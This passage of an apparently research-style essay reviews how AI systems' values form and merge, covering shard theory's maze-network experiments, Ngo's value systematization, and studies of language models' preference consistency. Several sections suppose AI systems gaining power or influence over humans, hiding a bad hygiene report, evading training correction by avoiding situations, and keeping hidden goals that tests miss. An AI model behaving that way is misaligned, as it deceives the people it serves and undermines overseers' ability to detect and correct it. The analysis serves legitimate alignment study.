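D₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, D₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and D₃ is the straight-line distance between those two squares. All three weights were positive, so the network was less likely to reach cheese that was further away on any of these measures. On mazes not used to fit it, the formula was right 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so the formula made over a third fewer errors.

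Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. A single planner could also explain the behavior. If it valued the cheese and the corner at fixed amounts and disliked walking, it too would pick up nearby cheese and leave distant cheese alone. Such a planner would compare the walk to the cheese with the walk to the corner. But the length of the walk from the decision square to the corner, used alone, predicted the outcome slightly worse than always guessing "cheese" did. The distance that mattered most was D₁, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and without it accuracy fell to 75.9%. That distance is of no use to a planner that has to follow corridors. It makes more sense as a measure of how much a maze resembles those in training.

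D₃ supports the patchwork for a similar reason, since an efficient planner's choices would depend on the number of steps to the cheese, not on how close it looks. The researchers interpret its effect to mean that seeing cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it. They are rightly more cautious about this than about the effect of D₂. They repeated the analysis on thirteen networks, trained with cheese in blocks from three-by-three to fifteen-by-fifteen. D₁ and D₂ had the same effect in all of them, but the effect of D₃ vanished in three and reversed in one. The distances are also strongly correlated with each other, so the statistics favour the patchwork without ruling out the planner.

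### Moving the cheese inside the network

The researchers also looked for the two goals inside the network. About halfway through its calculation, the network represents the maze as 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers called activations, for a total of 32,768. The researchers looked at pictures of the grids and found eleven channels in which the high values moved when the cheese moved.

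To check that the network used these channels, the researchers replaced the activations with those from a different maze. The swap changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the position of the cheese, along with something else that affects the network's choices. The contrast was weaker when averaged over every free square in 30 mazes. Swaps changed the move probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese was in a different place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place, compared with about 0.5% to 0.6% for swaps in eleven randomly chosen channels.

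Editing a single activation could redirect the network. When the researchers raised one number in channel 55 to 5.5, the network often walked to the matching part of the maze and left the real cheese alone. They measured this kind of control with a score, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along a route of t steps:

score = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares with no cheese, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. On a ten-step route, a score of 0.647 means the network has only a 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%, chance of making every move correctly. The edits worked best for squares near the route to the corner. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

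A different kind of edit acted on each goal separately. The researchers took the difference between the network's activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it. In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting this "cheese vector" made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese. They made a "top-right vector" in a similar way, by comparing a maze with a copy whose open squares reached further into the top-right corner. Adding that vector drew the network to the corner. In examples where they subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector, both effects appeared together. However, adding the cheese vector did not make the network more likely to go to the cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector did not keep it away from the corner.

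The two edits work independently, which is some evidence for two separate goals. However, subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and an agent with only one goal would also stop walking towards cheese it couldn't see. The edit may therefore have changed what the network detects without changing what it pursues. Mini and colleagues suggest that the top-right vector raises the priority of the corner, but this vector too may change only what the network detects. It comes from a change in the maze's layout, so it may just make a path to the corner appear open.

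Other researchers have steered language models by adding vectors to their activations, so the method works on much larger networks. A successful edit shows that something inside a model predictably affects its output, but not how many values the model has or whether a broader goal lies behind them.

### What a maze network can show about consolidation

The maze network was rewarded only for reaching the cheese, but it developed tendencies to seek both the cheese and the corner. Training on a single, simple objective therefore doesn't guarantee a single goal. This result is evidence against the idea that a system trained to earn reward will simply adopt the reward as its aim.

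The maze network is much weaker evidence about whether a mix of context-bound goals lasts. During training, seeking the cheese and seeking the corner never led the network to very different places, so having both goals barely hurt its performance. The money pump argument predicts that values will consolidate where conflicts between them cause losses, and here there were hardly any losses to avoid. The network also cannot examine its goals or rewrite its weights. Its two goals are therefore no evidence that a system able to notice such a conflict would leave it alone.

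Critics of shard theory expect broader training to partly consolidate a system's goals. The corner was a good stand-in for the cheese because the two were always close together during training. As a system trains on more kinds of task, fewer stand-ins match the reward in all of them, so training increasingly favours systems that aim at the reward itself. The other maze networks provide a small test of this. Two had trained with the cheese in the top-right square or the two-by-two block around it, and neither went after cheese outside the top-right area, so in practice they had only the unintended goal of reaching the corner. Networks trained with cheese in larger blocks did pursue it elsewhere, but even the one trained with cheese throughout a fifteen-by-fifteen block was less likely to reach cheese further from the corner. Variety seems to have added the intended goal without fully removing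 the unintended one, though all these networks trained on mazes, which is very little variety compared with a language model's training.

People have since tried to apply shard theory to language models that write out their reasoning, for example in the online discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* One contributor argues that the theory describes current language models fairly well, because they don't behave like maximisers and don't seem to aim at reward. The same contributor thinks it fits animals better than adult humans, and expects more intelligence and reflection to turn later systems into maximisers by default. The discussion contains no experiment that tests this opinion about where the theory stops applying.

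### Where shard theorists expect the shards to end up

The list of theses that opens the same discussion includes the claim that agentic shards, which pursue their goals strategically across many situations, will seize power. Shard theory therefore does not predict that every shard will keep its influence. For example, a person who wants to be healthy might take a route home that avoids the sweet shop. The craving for sweets then isn't activated, so no reward strengthens it, while each healthy day strengthens the wish to be healthy. Over the years, the craving loses influence even if the person never reasons their way out of it. One contributor raised this outcome as a criticism of shard theory before noticing it on the list, and was then unsure whether the theory describes only a stage on the way to something else.

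This form of consolidation needs an agent that can choose its situations. A chat assistant can't avoid situations that activate particular values, because users decide what to ask it. An agent that picks its own tasks over several weeks could steer away from those that activate some of its values. Avoidance also protects a weak shard in one respect, since training can't correct a tendency that never appears in behavior. Similarly, a person who has been avoiding a sweet shop may feel the full craving again the first time they have to walk past it.

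Turner described a more cooperative outcome in an online exchange. When another participant asked whether an agent made of shards would eventually turn into something like an expected utility maximiser, Turner agreed that a wide range of them would, given time and enough ability to modify themselves, but considered this a fairly mild claim. His example is an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. Its dog shard makes it daydream about dogs at work, so it does its job badly and ends up with less of everything it wants, including time and money for dogs. Both shards would do better under a way of deciding that prevented this.

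Turner sees a utility function as a measure that the agent makes for its own use. Suppose that at work, where its diamond shard is stronger, an agent will give up three dog walks for a diamond, and at home it will give up a diamond for one dog walk. Each time it makes both trades, it loses two walks. If it settles on a rate of two walks to a diamond in both places, the loss stops. This rate amounts to a small utility function, with 1 for a walk and 2 for a diamond, and is a compromise between values the agent already had.

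This is why he thinks the claim is mild. An agent could in theory satisfy some utility function by filling the universe with tiny objects that barely count as dogs or diamonds. But the agent, judging by its present values, would reject any function it could see leading there, so the one it chose should produce a life that is recognisably good by those values.

The other participant accepted that point but doubted it was very reassuring. Shards may not be capable enough to predict the consequences of adopting a utility function. A compromise that suits the AI's values may not suit ours. Competition might also push an agent to adopt a utility function before it has worked out a good one. And if the agent wants to stop its values from conflicting, it is unclear why it would stop at setting a rate for trading walks against diamonds when a function that covers every situation would prevent all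 such conflicts permanently.

Turner's original comment predicted less complete consistency. He wrote that the agent would become consistent first in situations where it expects to act, because working out what to do in situations it never expects to meet would waste effort. In a comment that *Contra “Strong Coherence”* quotes, he also denies that using utility as a "measuring stick" gives a person one utility function for all contexts. These statements fit together only if "expected utility maximiser" means an agent whose choices are consistent in the situations it expects, but whose values remain context-bound outside them. Knowing that the agent values one diamond at two walks tells us little about whether it would abandon a dog for a thousand diamonds.

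That makes Turner's forecast weaker than the usual picture of consolidation, and harder to test, because people mostly observe a system in situations like those it expects. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* doubts that the values would merge at all. It argues that the need to avoid waste affects how an agent acts on its values but does not replace them with a single ranking. Its main evidence is evolution, which selected animals only for passing on their genes but produced mammals that value play, friendship and love for their own sake. This is good evidence that a single selection pressure can produce many values, but weaker evidence about systems that can edit themselves. The post describes its argument as low-confidence speculation.

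### Whether shards describe anything in particular

Another objection is that shard theory may be too flexible to be wrong. One critic points out that anyone can divide almost any agent's behaviour into fragments. A chess program whose only goal is to win defends its queen when it is attacked and takes a pawn when nothing protects it. An observer could accurately describe this as a queen shard and a pawn shard, each active in its own context, but the description would hide the single goal that produces both behaviours. Shah objected to coherence arguments because any behaviour fits some utility function. Any behaviour also fits some set of fragments, so being able to describe a system in fragments is no evidence that it has a patchwork of values.

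Under shard theory, the fragments also have different aims, and past rewards explain which fragments exist. We should therefore be able to use an agent's training to predict what it will do in a new situation. Turner made such predictions about the maze network before studying its behaviour in detail. He expected it to go for the cheese in some mazes and the top-right corner in others, and it did. This was a modest success, since he knew that the cheese had always been near that corner in training, and he could not calculate in advance how often the network would go for each.

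The theory's mechanism also gives a reason to doubt the forecast of a lasting patchwork. If rewards strengthen whatever computation led to them, they can strengthen habits of thought as well as a taste for juice. One such habit is checking that a plan doesn't undo earlier work. It leads to better results in coding, in scheduling and in running a shop, so each kind of task strengthens it. Most shards stay tied to a few contexts because they lead to reward only there. A habit of avoiding waste would lead to reward on almost any long task that a developer scores, so it might become active almost everywhere.

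Such a habit, like the rule that lets each week's first price list stand, could make an agent more consistent without settling which of its values should take priority. If training covers only single tasks, the agent may apply the habit only within each task and never check whether its work for the hospital undoes its work for the shop.

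## How reflection might merge many values into a few

Reflection might do more to merge an agent's values than a habit of avoiding waste would, because an agent that examines its values may notice that several of them have something in common. In *Value systematization*, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo defines the title term as a process in which an agent learns to represent its old values as examples or special cases of simpler values that apply more broadly.

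The clearest parallels come from science. Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity, and evolutionary theory explained most animal behaviour as helping animals pass on their genes. Scientists kept most of what they had believed, corrected some of it, and could answer questions that the old ideas had left open. However, an agent can check a new value only against its existing values, not against data as scientists do with a theory. Ngo calls the pull to preserve existing values conservatism, and describes systematization as a trade-off between conservatism and simplicity.

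Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about one thing, maximising welfare. Their theory gives clear answers where ordinary morality is vague, but they have to accept conclusions that most people reject. Other people's values change less drastically. Someone who cares about family and friends may extend that concern to strangers, and someone with separate worries about rivers, forests and whales may come to care about the environment as a whole.

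Ngo also cites moral foundations theory, in which human morality rests on five foundations, including concern about harm. Many Westerners treat the other four as ways of preventing harm. They are much less likely than other people to condemn an act that breaks a taboo but hurts nobody, such as eating a dead person who had agreed to it.

### From three rules to one

Suppose an AI assistant that handles a bakery's accounts and letters has three rules: do not steal, do not cheat and do not lie. It notices that stealing, cheating and lying usually hurt someone, decides that this is why they are wrong, and replaces the three rules with "do not harm".

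The assistant keeps most of its old verdicts. It still refuses to charge a customer twice, or to tell someone with an allergy that a cake contains no nuts. But if the owner asks it to tell a nervous apprentice that his dense, burnt first loaf turned out well, it now agrees, because it expects the lie to encourage him and hurt nobody. It used to refuse such a request because it would be lying. It will also let the bakery keep a 40-dollar deposit that nobody will ever claim.

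The new rule also forbids things the old ones allowed. The owner might want to send the staff an accurate advertisement for a loan that will ruin some of them. Sending it would involve no theft, cheating or lying, but it would cause harm.

How much changes depends on what counts as harm. If deceiving people harms them even when they never find out, the assistant must refuse to lie to the apprentice after all. But then it has to count deception as a harm, and probably also taking people's property and gaining an unfair advantage, so its definition of harm contains the three old rules.

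It also matters whether "do not harm" remains a limit on what the assistant does. The assistant can always respect a limit by doing nothing. If the rule becomes "minimise harm", the assistant has a goal that applies to everything. It might steal medicine from one customer to treat two others, and it would have no reason to stop when it finished the bakery's letters. Ngo's safety concern is about values with this scope.

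### Bargaining, or leaving the rules alone

Suppose a thief has hidden a stolen violin in the bakery's storeroom and phones to ask whether it is still there. If the assistant tells the truth or stays silent, the thief will come and take it. If "do not steal" also forbids helping a thief keep stolen goods, the assistant can't obey both that rule and "do not lie".

It might leave its rules as they are and follow whichever one seems stronger at the time. Or it could settle the conflict as two people with different interests would, by agreeing on terms. For example, it might lie when the owner would otherwise lose something valuable, and tell the truth when only a trifle is at stake. Ngo has since used the term coalitional agency (2025) for an approach that treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents with goals of their own. The three results give different verdicts on the same cases:

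| Case | Rules left alone | Rules after a bargain | "Do not harm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge a customer twice | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Tell the apprentice his bad loaf was good | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Keep the unclaimed deposit | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Send the accurate advertisement for a ruinous loan | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Lie to the thief to save a violin | Depends on the moment | Allowed | Allowed |
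| Lie to the thief to save a pencil | Depends on the moment | Forbidden | Allowed |

Bargaining changes the assistant's judgments only where its rules conflict. Systematizing also changes its judgments about the apprentice, the deposit and the loan, where the three rules don't conflict. If the assistant also valued kindness, kindness would conflict with honesty in the apprentice's case, and a bargain might then permit the lie, but the assistant would still value honesty for its own sake.

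A bargain therefore makes choices consistent without reducing the number of values. The agent that settled on an exchange rate of two dog walks to a diamond still had both values. But a bargain can be very unequal, and Ngo warns that one value may end up with almost no influence. His example is a person who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty is only a means to welfare, and starts lying whenever it is useful.

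### Why an agent would change its rules

Ngo argues, in part, that separate rules leave too much undecided. The bakery's rules don't determine what to do about the violin, and "do not lie" doesn't specify whether an accurate but misleading answer counts as a lie. He expects highly capable systems to be able to notice when part of their thinking doesn't make sense and correct it.

One commenter on *Value systematization* asked why conflicting values are a problem, since people constantly follow whichever intuition feels stronger. Another, Thane Ruthenis, pointed out that people with strict moral rules hesitate when two rules clash but still choose. One can model them as agents with several utility functions who pick the action with the highest total utility.

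Ngo answered that this only moves the vagueness elsewhere. Rules clash in a small share of situations, and the choice in those situations depends on fine details of how strongly each rule applies. An assistant that follows the stronger intuition might lie to save a violin but tell the truth when a cello is at stake, without being able to explain the difference. Following the stronger intuition is therefore arbitrary, but an agent that doesn't mind being arbitrary has no reason to stop. Ngo claims only that agents will systematize their values insofar as they care about simplicity or about having well-defined preferences in many situations.

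An agent that wants clear answers can also get them more easily, by adding an exception. "Do not lie, except to keep stolen goods from a thief" settles the violin case without changing the answer in the case of the apprentice's loaf. The commenter who suggested this compared it to chess, where experts refine their rules and add exceptions as they improve. Another commenter objected that chess has a single goal, winning, behind all the exceptions. But a player learns from the sense that one move was better than another, and an agent could have that sense about moral choices without a single goal behind them.

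New concepts may also change old values. Before Darwin, people thought of organisms as well fitted to their surroundings, an idea bound up with religious belief. Ngo argues that Darwin's theory showed this idea was too vague and changed what people meant by fitness. An agent that values something vague may likewise have to decide what it values once it understands the thing better. Ruthenis replied that a broader understanding needn't change a value whose object the agent already understood correctly. Someone who learns how a friend's job affects society doesn't love the friend differently, unless they also care about those effects or the people who suffer from them. Both can be right, because concepts like "lie" and "steal" are clear in most cases and vague in a few. New concepts may change how an agent judges the vague cases and leave most of its other verdicts the same.

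### Reflection that divides instead of merging

Ruthenis's more basic objection is that an agent that values X, Y and Z has no reason to start valuing W instead, even if W neatly explains why it values all three. It might use W to make quick decisions, but it would check the results against X, Y and Z. The bakery assistant would use "do not harm" when in a hurry. When it noticed that this shortcut permitted a lie to the apprentice, it would correct the shortcut and keep its rule against lying.

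A formal model supports part of this objection. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove that an agent can expect to gain by refining its values before it acts. In their model, the agent reflects by dividing an option into more specific versions and working out how much it values each.

Take the poet who is leaving his job to live off his poems. Suppose an assistant rates "tell him the truth" at 5 and "praise his poems" at 4. It could tell him the truth bluntly, or together with advice about keeping a part-time job. It expects one of these versions to turn out to be worth 8 and the other 2, but doesn't yet know which. If it acts at once, it is equally likely to use either, so the option is worth:

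0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5

If it thinks first, it can pick the version worth 8, so it expects to gain 3.

Thinking also takes time. London and Mohseni show that when each round of refinement takes the same effort and brings less than the last, the agent should continue only while the expected gain is worth the effort. If successive rounds bring gains of 3, 1 and 0.3, and each takes effort valued at 0.5, the agent should stop after two, with a net gain of 3. A limited agent could therefore have good reason to leave many of its values unexamined.

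Reflection of this kind can also settle a conflict without merging the values involved or weighing one against the other. Suppose the assistant scores honesty and kindness separately:

| Option | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Praise the poems | 2 | 6 |
| Tell him the truth | 9 | 4 |
| Tell him bluntly | 9 | 1 |
| Tell him, with advice about part-time work | 9 | 7 |

With only the first two options, the assistant must decide how to trade off honesty against kindness. Once it divides the second option, the version with advice is at least as honest and at least as kind as every other option. Such a version won't always exist, and the theorem shows only that refining the options can reveal one.

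The proofs assume that the agent's current rating of an option equals the average rating it expects to give that option after refinement. The assistant above met this condition because it rated the option at 5 and expected its refined rating to be 8 or 2. The proofs don't cover an agent that expects reflection to replace its values. The model therefore gives an agent a reason to understand its values better, but no reason to replace three rules with one. London and Mohseni argue that acknowledging several ultimate values may lead to better results in the long run. They grant that an agent with a single utility function may be harder to exploit, but think such a function can miss much of what a limited agent cares about.

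### Compiling habits into a goal

If an agent's own values don't favour merging, something must give it a separate drive to merge them, strong enough to override those values. Ruthenis described how training might create such a drive. He calls the merging "value compilation" because the agent turns many habits into one explicit goal.

His story starts with a system that has no general reasoning, only habits tied to particular contexts, much like shards. With more training, the system begins to reason and can plan towards any outcome it has a concept of, so training now has to give this ability a target. The system may have no concept of the training objective, just as people in the Stone Age had no concept of genetic fitness, which leaves only its habits to build a target from. No single habit is a good substitute for the objective, but together they are a fairly good one. Training therefore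 instils an overriding drive to work out what the habits are jointly for, and to pursue that.

The bakery assistant might have learned to refund overcharged customers, warn them about allergies and answer complaints quickly. It looks for a purpose that would explain these habits and concludes that they all bring customers back. It then pursues that goal directly, sending out harmless vouchers but also hiding a bad hygiene report. If it had first compared only the refunds and the warnings, it might have settled on customers' welfare and then interpreted quick replies as serving that. The order in which a system examines its habits could therefore affect which goal it reaches.

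The goal differs from the training objective because the habits were an imperfect guide to the objective and the system can misread the habits. Ruthenis still finds this story plausible but convoluted, and he now prefers a simpler one. Someone who cares about Alice and Bob and begins to think about national politics will find it useful to aim for a good economy, which helps them both. But people forget that the economy is a means, and those who often think on a large scale gradually come to value large-scale things for their own sake. An ideal agent would always remember that it wanted a good economy for Alice and Bob's sake.

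On this account, people's values merge because people lose track of the reasons behind them, so merging is a failure of reflection. Ngo accepts that this is probably part of what happens in humans, but thinks people's need for well-defined values explains more. Something similar could happen to a language model. If developers train it on its own reasoning, and that reasoning often uses "do not harm" without checking it against the old rules, the model may come to rely more on the shortcut and less on the rules.

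### Whether one broad value is simpler

Ngo's other main reason to expect merging is that training favours simple solutions. His closest example is grokking, and he sums up value systematization as "grokking values". In grokking, a network's performance on new examples improves sharply if training continues long after it has mastered the training examples. The usual explanation is that training gradually replaces memorised answers with a simpler general method. Developers often encourage this with weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small.

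Grokking is a weaker analogy for merging values than it seems. In grokking, the general method gives the right answers to new examples. For values, the only outside check during training is reward, and three separate rules can earn as much reward as "do not harm". The argument therefore depends on whether one broad value is simpler for a network to store than three separate rules.

A broad value is short, but an agent that relies on it must work out what it implies. A utilitarian who calculated the effect on total welfare before every remark would get little done. Ngo answers that agents can do the calculation once and save the result, for example that lying usually hurts people. These shortcuts also take up space. If an agent needs n local rules that cost c each to store, and could replace them with one broad value that costs b plus n shortcuts that cost s each, the broad value is simpler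 only if

b < n(c − s)

Suppose each rule has complexity c = 10 and the broad value has complexity b = 12. If each shortcut has complexity 4, three rules total 30, while the broad value and its three shortcuts total 24. If each shortcut has complexity 9, the broad value and its shortcuts total 39, and merging would be simpler only with at least 13 rules. A shortcut such as "lying usually hurts people" seems about as complicated as "do not lie", so a system with few values has little to gain by merging them. Merging helps more if the system has many local rules, or has time to work out what a broad value implies each time instead of storing shortcuts.

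Training may not favour simplicity in this way, because it acts on the whole network. Ngo accepts that simpler values might need more complicated strategies, and thinks the argument needs a more sophisticated notion of simplicity. One commenter expects training to favour the simplest network overall, which would usually store some ready-made answers and not be fully systematized.

A preference for simplicity can also make values narrower. Suppose a system learns to value acquiring resources, and developers then train it in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing only money earns just as much reward there, and if that value is simpler, it may replace the broader one. Ngo calls this value concretization. A preference for simplicity might also remove a value. If a system merges all its values except one, the one left over will look disproportionately complicated, and training may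 discard it. As Ruthenis put it, "The simplest values are no values", so the preference for simplicity needs some limit.

It is unclear from the argument whether more capable systems will merge their values more. Ngo expects early systems with human-level general abilities to be more conservative than people, because human brains have less capacity and data than artificial networks and so depend more on simplicity. A larger network has more room for local rules. But better reasoning favors merging, because it makes a broad value easier to apply.

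### How merging could produce dangerous goals

Ngo expects early training to produce a mix of values closely tied to whatever earned reward. Some will be values users generally approve of, such as honesty. Others, such as appearing trustworthy, will be present because people rewarded them by mistake. He expects the system to behave acceptably at first, with the good values restraining the bad ones, because extreme misconduct would conflict with many of its values at once.

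Merging could remove that restraint. A system that values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might come to see both as examples of gaining influence over humans. One that values curiosity, access to more tools and stockpiling resources might merge these into the goal of gaining power over the world. Other combinations look much better. Obedience and human morality might merge into the goal of doing what a person would have wanted in ideal conditions. Ngo worries that developers would find it hard to predict or detect which kind of goal a system ends up with.

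One commenter found it more plausible that a system would seek power as a means to something else, as political movements do. Ngo replied that a system's ultimate goals will probably resemble whatever training rewarded, which may well include curiosity and gathering resources. They disagree about whether training makes systems value these things for their own sake or only as a means to other goals.

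A system could also change its goals with little change in its behaviour. It may at first be honest because it values honesty, then, after its values merge, give the same honest answers because honesty helps it gain influence. Ngo compares this to a politician who promises to govern well and thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election, so there is no secret plan to discover beforehand. Tests that a system passes before its values merge therefore don't show which goals it will have afterwards.

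Value concretization might counteract this merging. A system that behaves well only to further a hidden goal can earn the same reward as one that values good behaviour directly. If the hidden goal rarely affects what the system does, it may be simpler for the system to lose the goal and keep the good behaviour.

### How far the human comparison goes

Most of the evidence that reflection merges values comes from people, and Ngo warns against relying on it too heavily. He points out that people systematize their moral views much more than other preferences, and rarely feel the need to systematize their taste in food, for example. He thinks AI systems may systematize their values much less than people do.

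The urge to reduce moral values to a few principles may come from upbringing more than intelligence. A commenter on *Value systematization* cited the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's observation that educated Westerners are the most inclined to justify moral judgements by appeal to harm, while working-class people in the same countries do so less. Another commenter suggested social motives, since philosophers gain status from simple theories and simple values are easier to display to others. A language model could learn the same habit from its training text, but that would be a different cause from the simplicity or conflict that Ngo describes.

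Some people who claim to have merged their values may have changed only how they describe them. One commenter suspects that many self-described "hardcore utilitarians" have a somewhat confused verbal part that conflicts with the rest of them and sometimes suppresses it. Another argued that writing down a simple principle leaves the old values in place, so someone who follows the principle against those values will probably feel bad. The same could happen with a language model that states a single principle in its chain of thought, since stating it doesn't change the model's weights.

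Ngo replies that some people systematize much more than others, even at similar levels of intelligence. This supports his view that systematization is a distinct process, but it also suggests that intelligence alone doesn't determine how much people systematize. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that humans, the most capable animals, still have many values.

Becoming more capable also involves different activities from reconciling one's values. A person learns a trade, saves money and makes useful contacts to get more done. Reconciling one's values may mean months of asking what one wants, which takes time from everything else, and some people spend their lives on it and accomplish little. An AI system with limited computing power faces the same choice between learning about the world and examining itself.

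Training on long tasks pushes a system to keep its aim fixed, but only until each task is done. A builder can follow one set of plans for a year without deciding whether family matters more than work.

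## Whether language models' preferences become more consistent with capability

Researchers can measure whether more capable language models choose more consistently by asking them thousands of questions about their preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models in *Utility Engineering* and reported that the more capable models were more consistent. Other researchers have since asked newer models harder questions and found much less consistency, and little sign that it increases with model size.

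### Turning choices into utilities

Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". They showed a model two at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question ten times and swapped the order of the two options, because models sometimes favour one letter. The share of answers that favour an outcome is its win rate. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them and kept adding pairs of outcomes whose estimated utilities were still close.

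They then fitted a statistical model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². For each question, the language model in effect draws one value from each curve and picks the outcome with the higher draw, so

P(x beats y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ turns the distance between the means into a probability. A distance of 0 gives 50%, 0.5 gives 69%, and 1 gives 84%.

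Suppose a model picks a parrot over a kayak 69% of the time, and the kayak over ten dollars 84% of the time. If every outcome has a variance of ½, the difference between any two has a standard deviation of 1, so the parrot's mean is 0.5 above the kayak's, and the kayak's is 1 above that of ten dollars. With ten dollars at 0, the kayak is at 1 and the parrot at 1.5. The model should then pick the parrot over ten dollars 93% of the time, since Φ(1.5) is 0.93. If it does, the three means account for all its choices among these outcomes.

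Now suppose the model picks the parrot over ten dollars only 60% of the time. No means and variances reproduce all three rates. A fit that spreads the error evenly predicts 53%, 72% and 75% instead of the real 69%, 84% and 60%. It still predicts the right favourite in every pair, and Mazeika and colleagues scored their fits on how well they predicted the favourite, using choices they had left out of the fitting. A high score therefore means that a model's choices follow one order, even if the strengths of its preferences don't fit together. A cycle does lower the score, because if the model usually picked ten dollars over the parrot, any ranking would get at least one of the three pairs wrong.

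### What improved with scale

Mazeika and colleagues compared the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of higher-scoring models more accurately. Preference cycles also became rarer, and in the largest models the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1%. Larger models also answered repeated questions more consistently, which the researchers interpret as a sign of completeness.

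They also tested whether the utilities behave like those of an expected utility maximiser. They offered lotteries, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, fitted a separate utility to each lottery, and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. The difference shrank as capability rose, even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average over the possible candidates, weighted by their chances. The method doesn't guarantee this result, because it fits utilities to how often one outcome beats another, without requiring a lottery's utility to match the average for its prizes.

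The models' fitted utilities matched their unprompted decisions less closely. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the outcome with their highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often.

More capable models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models were pretrained on much the same text. If so, a model could acquire a consistent preference order by learning what people generally think of parrots, kayaks and asteroids. This would not require its values to merge or anyone to penalise it for circular preferences.

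Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, and the stronger the preference, the worse they rated its reversal. This resembles the conservatism Ngo describes, though the researchers found no sign that current models act on it. Fine-tuning could still change a small model's ranking with fairly little training. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 questions to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

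### What a good fit leaves open

Philosophers often object that utility functions are easy to construct. If a set of choices contains no cycles, one can rank the options from worst to best and use the ranks as utilities. Even when there are cycles, some set of numbers fits best. A model that always picked whichever description came first alphabetically would make choices with no cycles, a fitted utility function would predict those choices perfectly, and swapping the order of the options wouldn't change what it picked.

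Mazeika and colleagues have an answer to this version of the objection. They asked the same questions in seven languages, with typing errors, and with different labels for the options, and the utilities changed little. A model that ranked options alphabetically would rank them differently in Arabic. The utilities also predicted choices left out of the fit, whereas any ranking would predict random answers only about half the time. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to seven newer models predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. The "utility-behavior gap" in that paper's title, however, is a reason not to treat such a ranking as a guide to what a model will work for.

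A good fit is therefore evidence that a model ranks a fixed list in a stable order, but a collection of unrelated values can also produce such an order. A model could rank the parrot above the kayak because it values animals, and a government shutdown above an asteroid because it values human lives.

The method can also hide gaps in a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between a car and a sum of money. It chose the car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car, whichever option came first. When the sum was $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. The researchers interpret this as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to pick a letter. They averaged the results from the two orders, which gave each option 50%, and the fitted utilities then predicted other choices better.

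A preferential gap would produce the same pattern. If GPT-4o is indifferent between 3,000 dollars and the car, then by Thornley's test it should choose 3,100 dollars over the car in both orders. If it instead answers "A" in both orders for every sum from 2,000 to 6,000 dollars, it has a gap. The three sums aren't enough to distinguish indifference from a gap. Steady answers wouldn't rule out a gap either, because a model that must choose between two options it can't rank may pick the same one every time.

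Averaging can even produce a ranking that a model never shows. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models, with reasoning switched off, which of two moral violations was worse. Each violation broke one of seven principles, such as fairness or loyalty. Every model answered 12 sets of these questions, which differed in how severe the violations were and which option came first. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's favoured answers fitted a single ranking of the principles. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and random answers would fit some ranking only about once in 416 sets, so the models' choices had some structure, but it was weak. Only 8 sets still fitted a ranking under a stricter test, which required the model to favour one side of every pair at least 90% of the time, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

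Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of cycles, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over its 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking. For three of them, it matched none of the sets that went into it. An invented example with two sets and three violations shows how this happens:

| | Injury worse than theft | Theft worse than disloyalty | Injury worse than disloyalty | Ranking, worst first |
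|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 60% | 90% | 90% | Injury, theft, disloyalty |
| Set 2 | 10% | 90% | 40% | Theft, disloyalty, injury |
| Average | 35% | 90% | 65% | Theft, injury, disloyalty |

Mazeika and colleagues pooled less than this, averaging only over repeated questions and the order of the options. But that order often affected the five models' choices, even though it was the change that most clearly should not have mattered.

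### One hundred ladders

In *Incoherent Values?*, Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Seth Lazar devised a test that a ranking fitted to a model's preferences can fail. They reason that a model with stable values should extend them to new cases. If it prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it instead prefers B to the improved A, its preferences form a cycle, because it also prefers the improved A to A.

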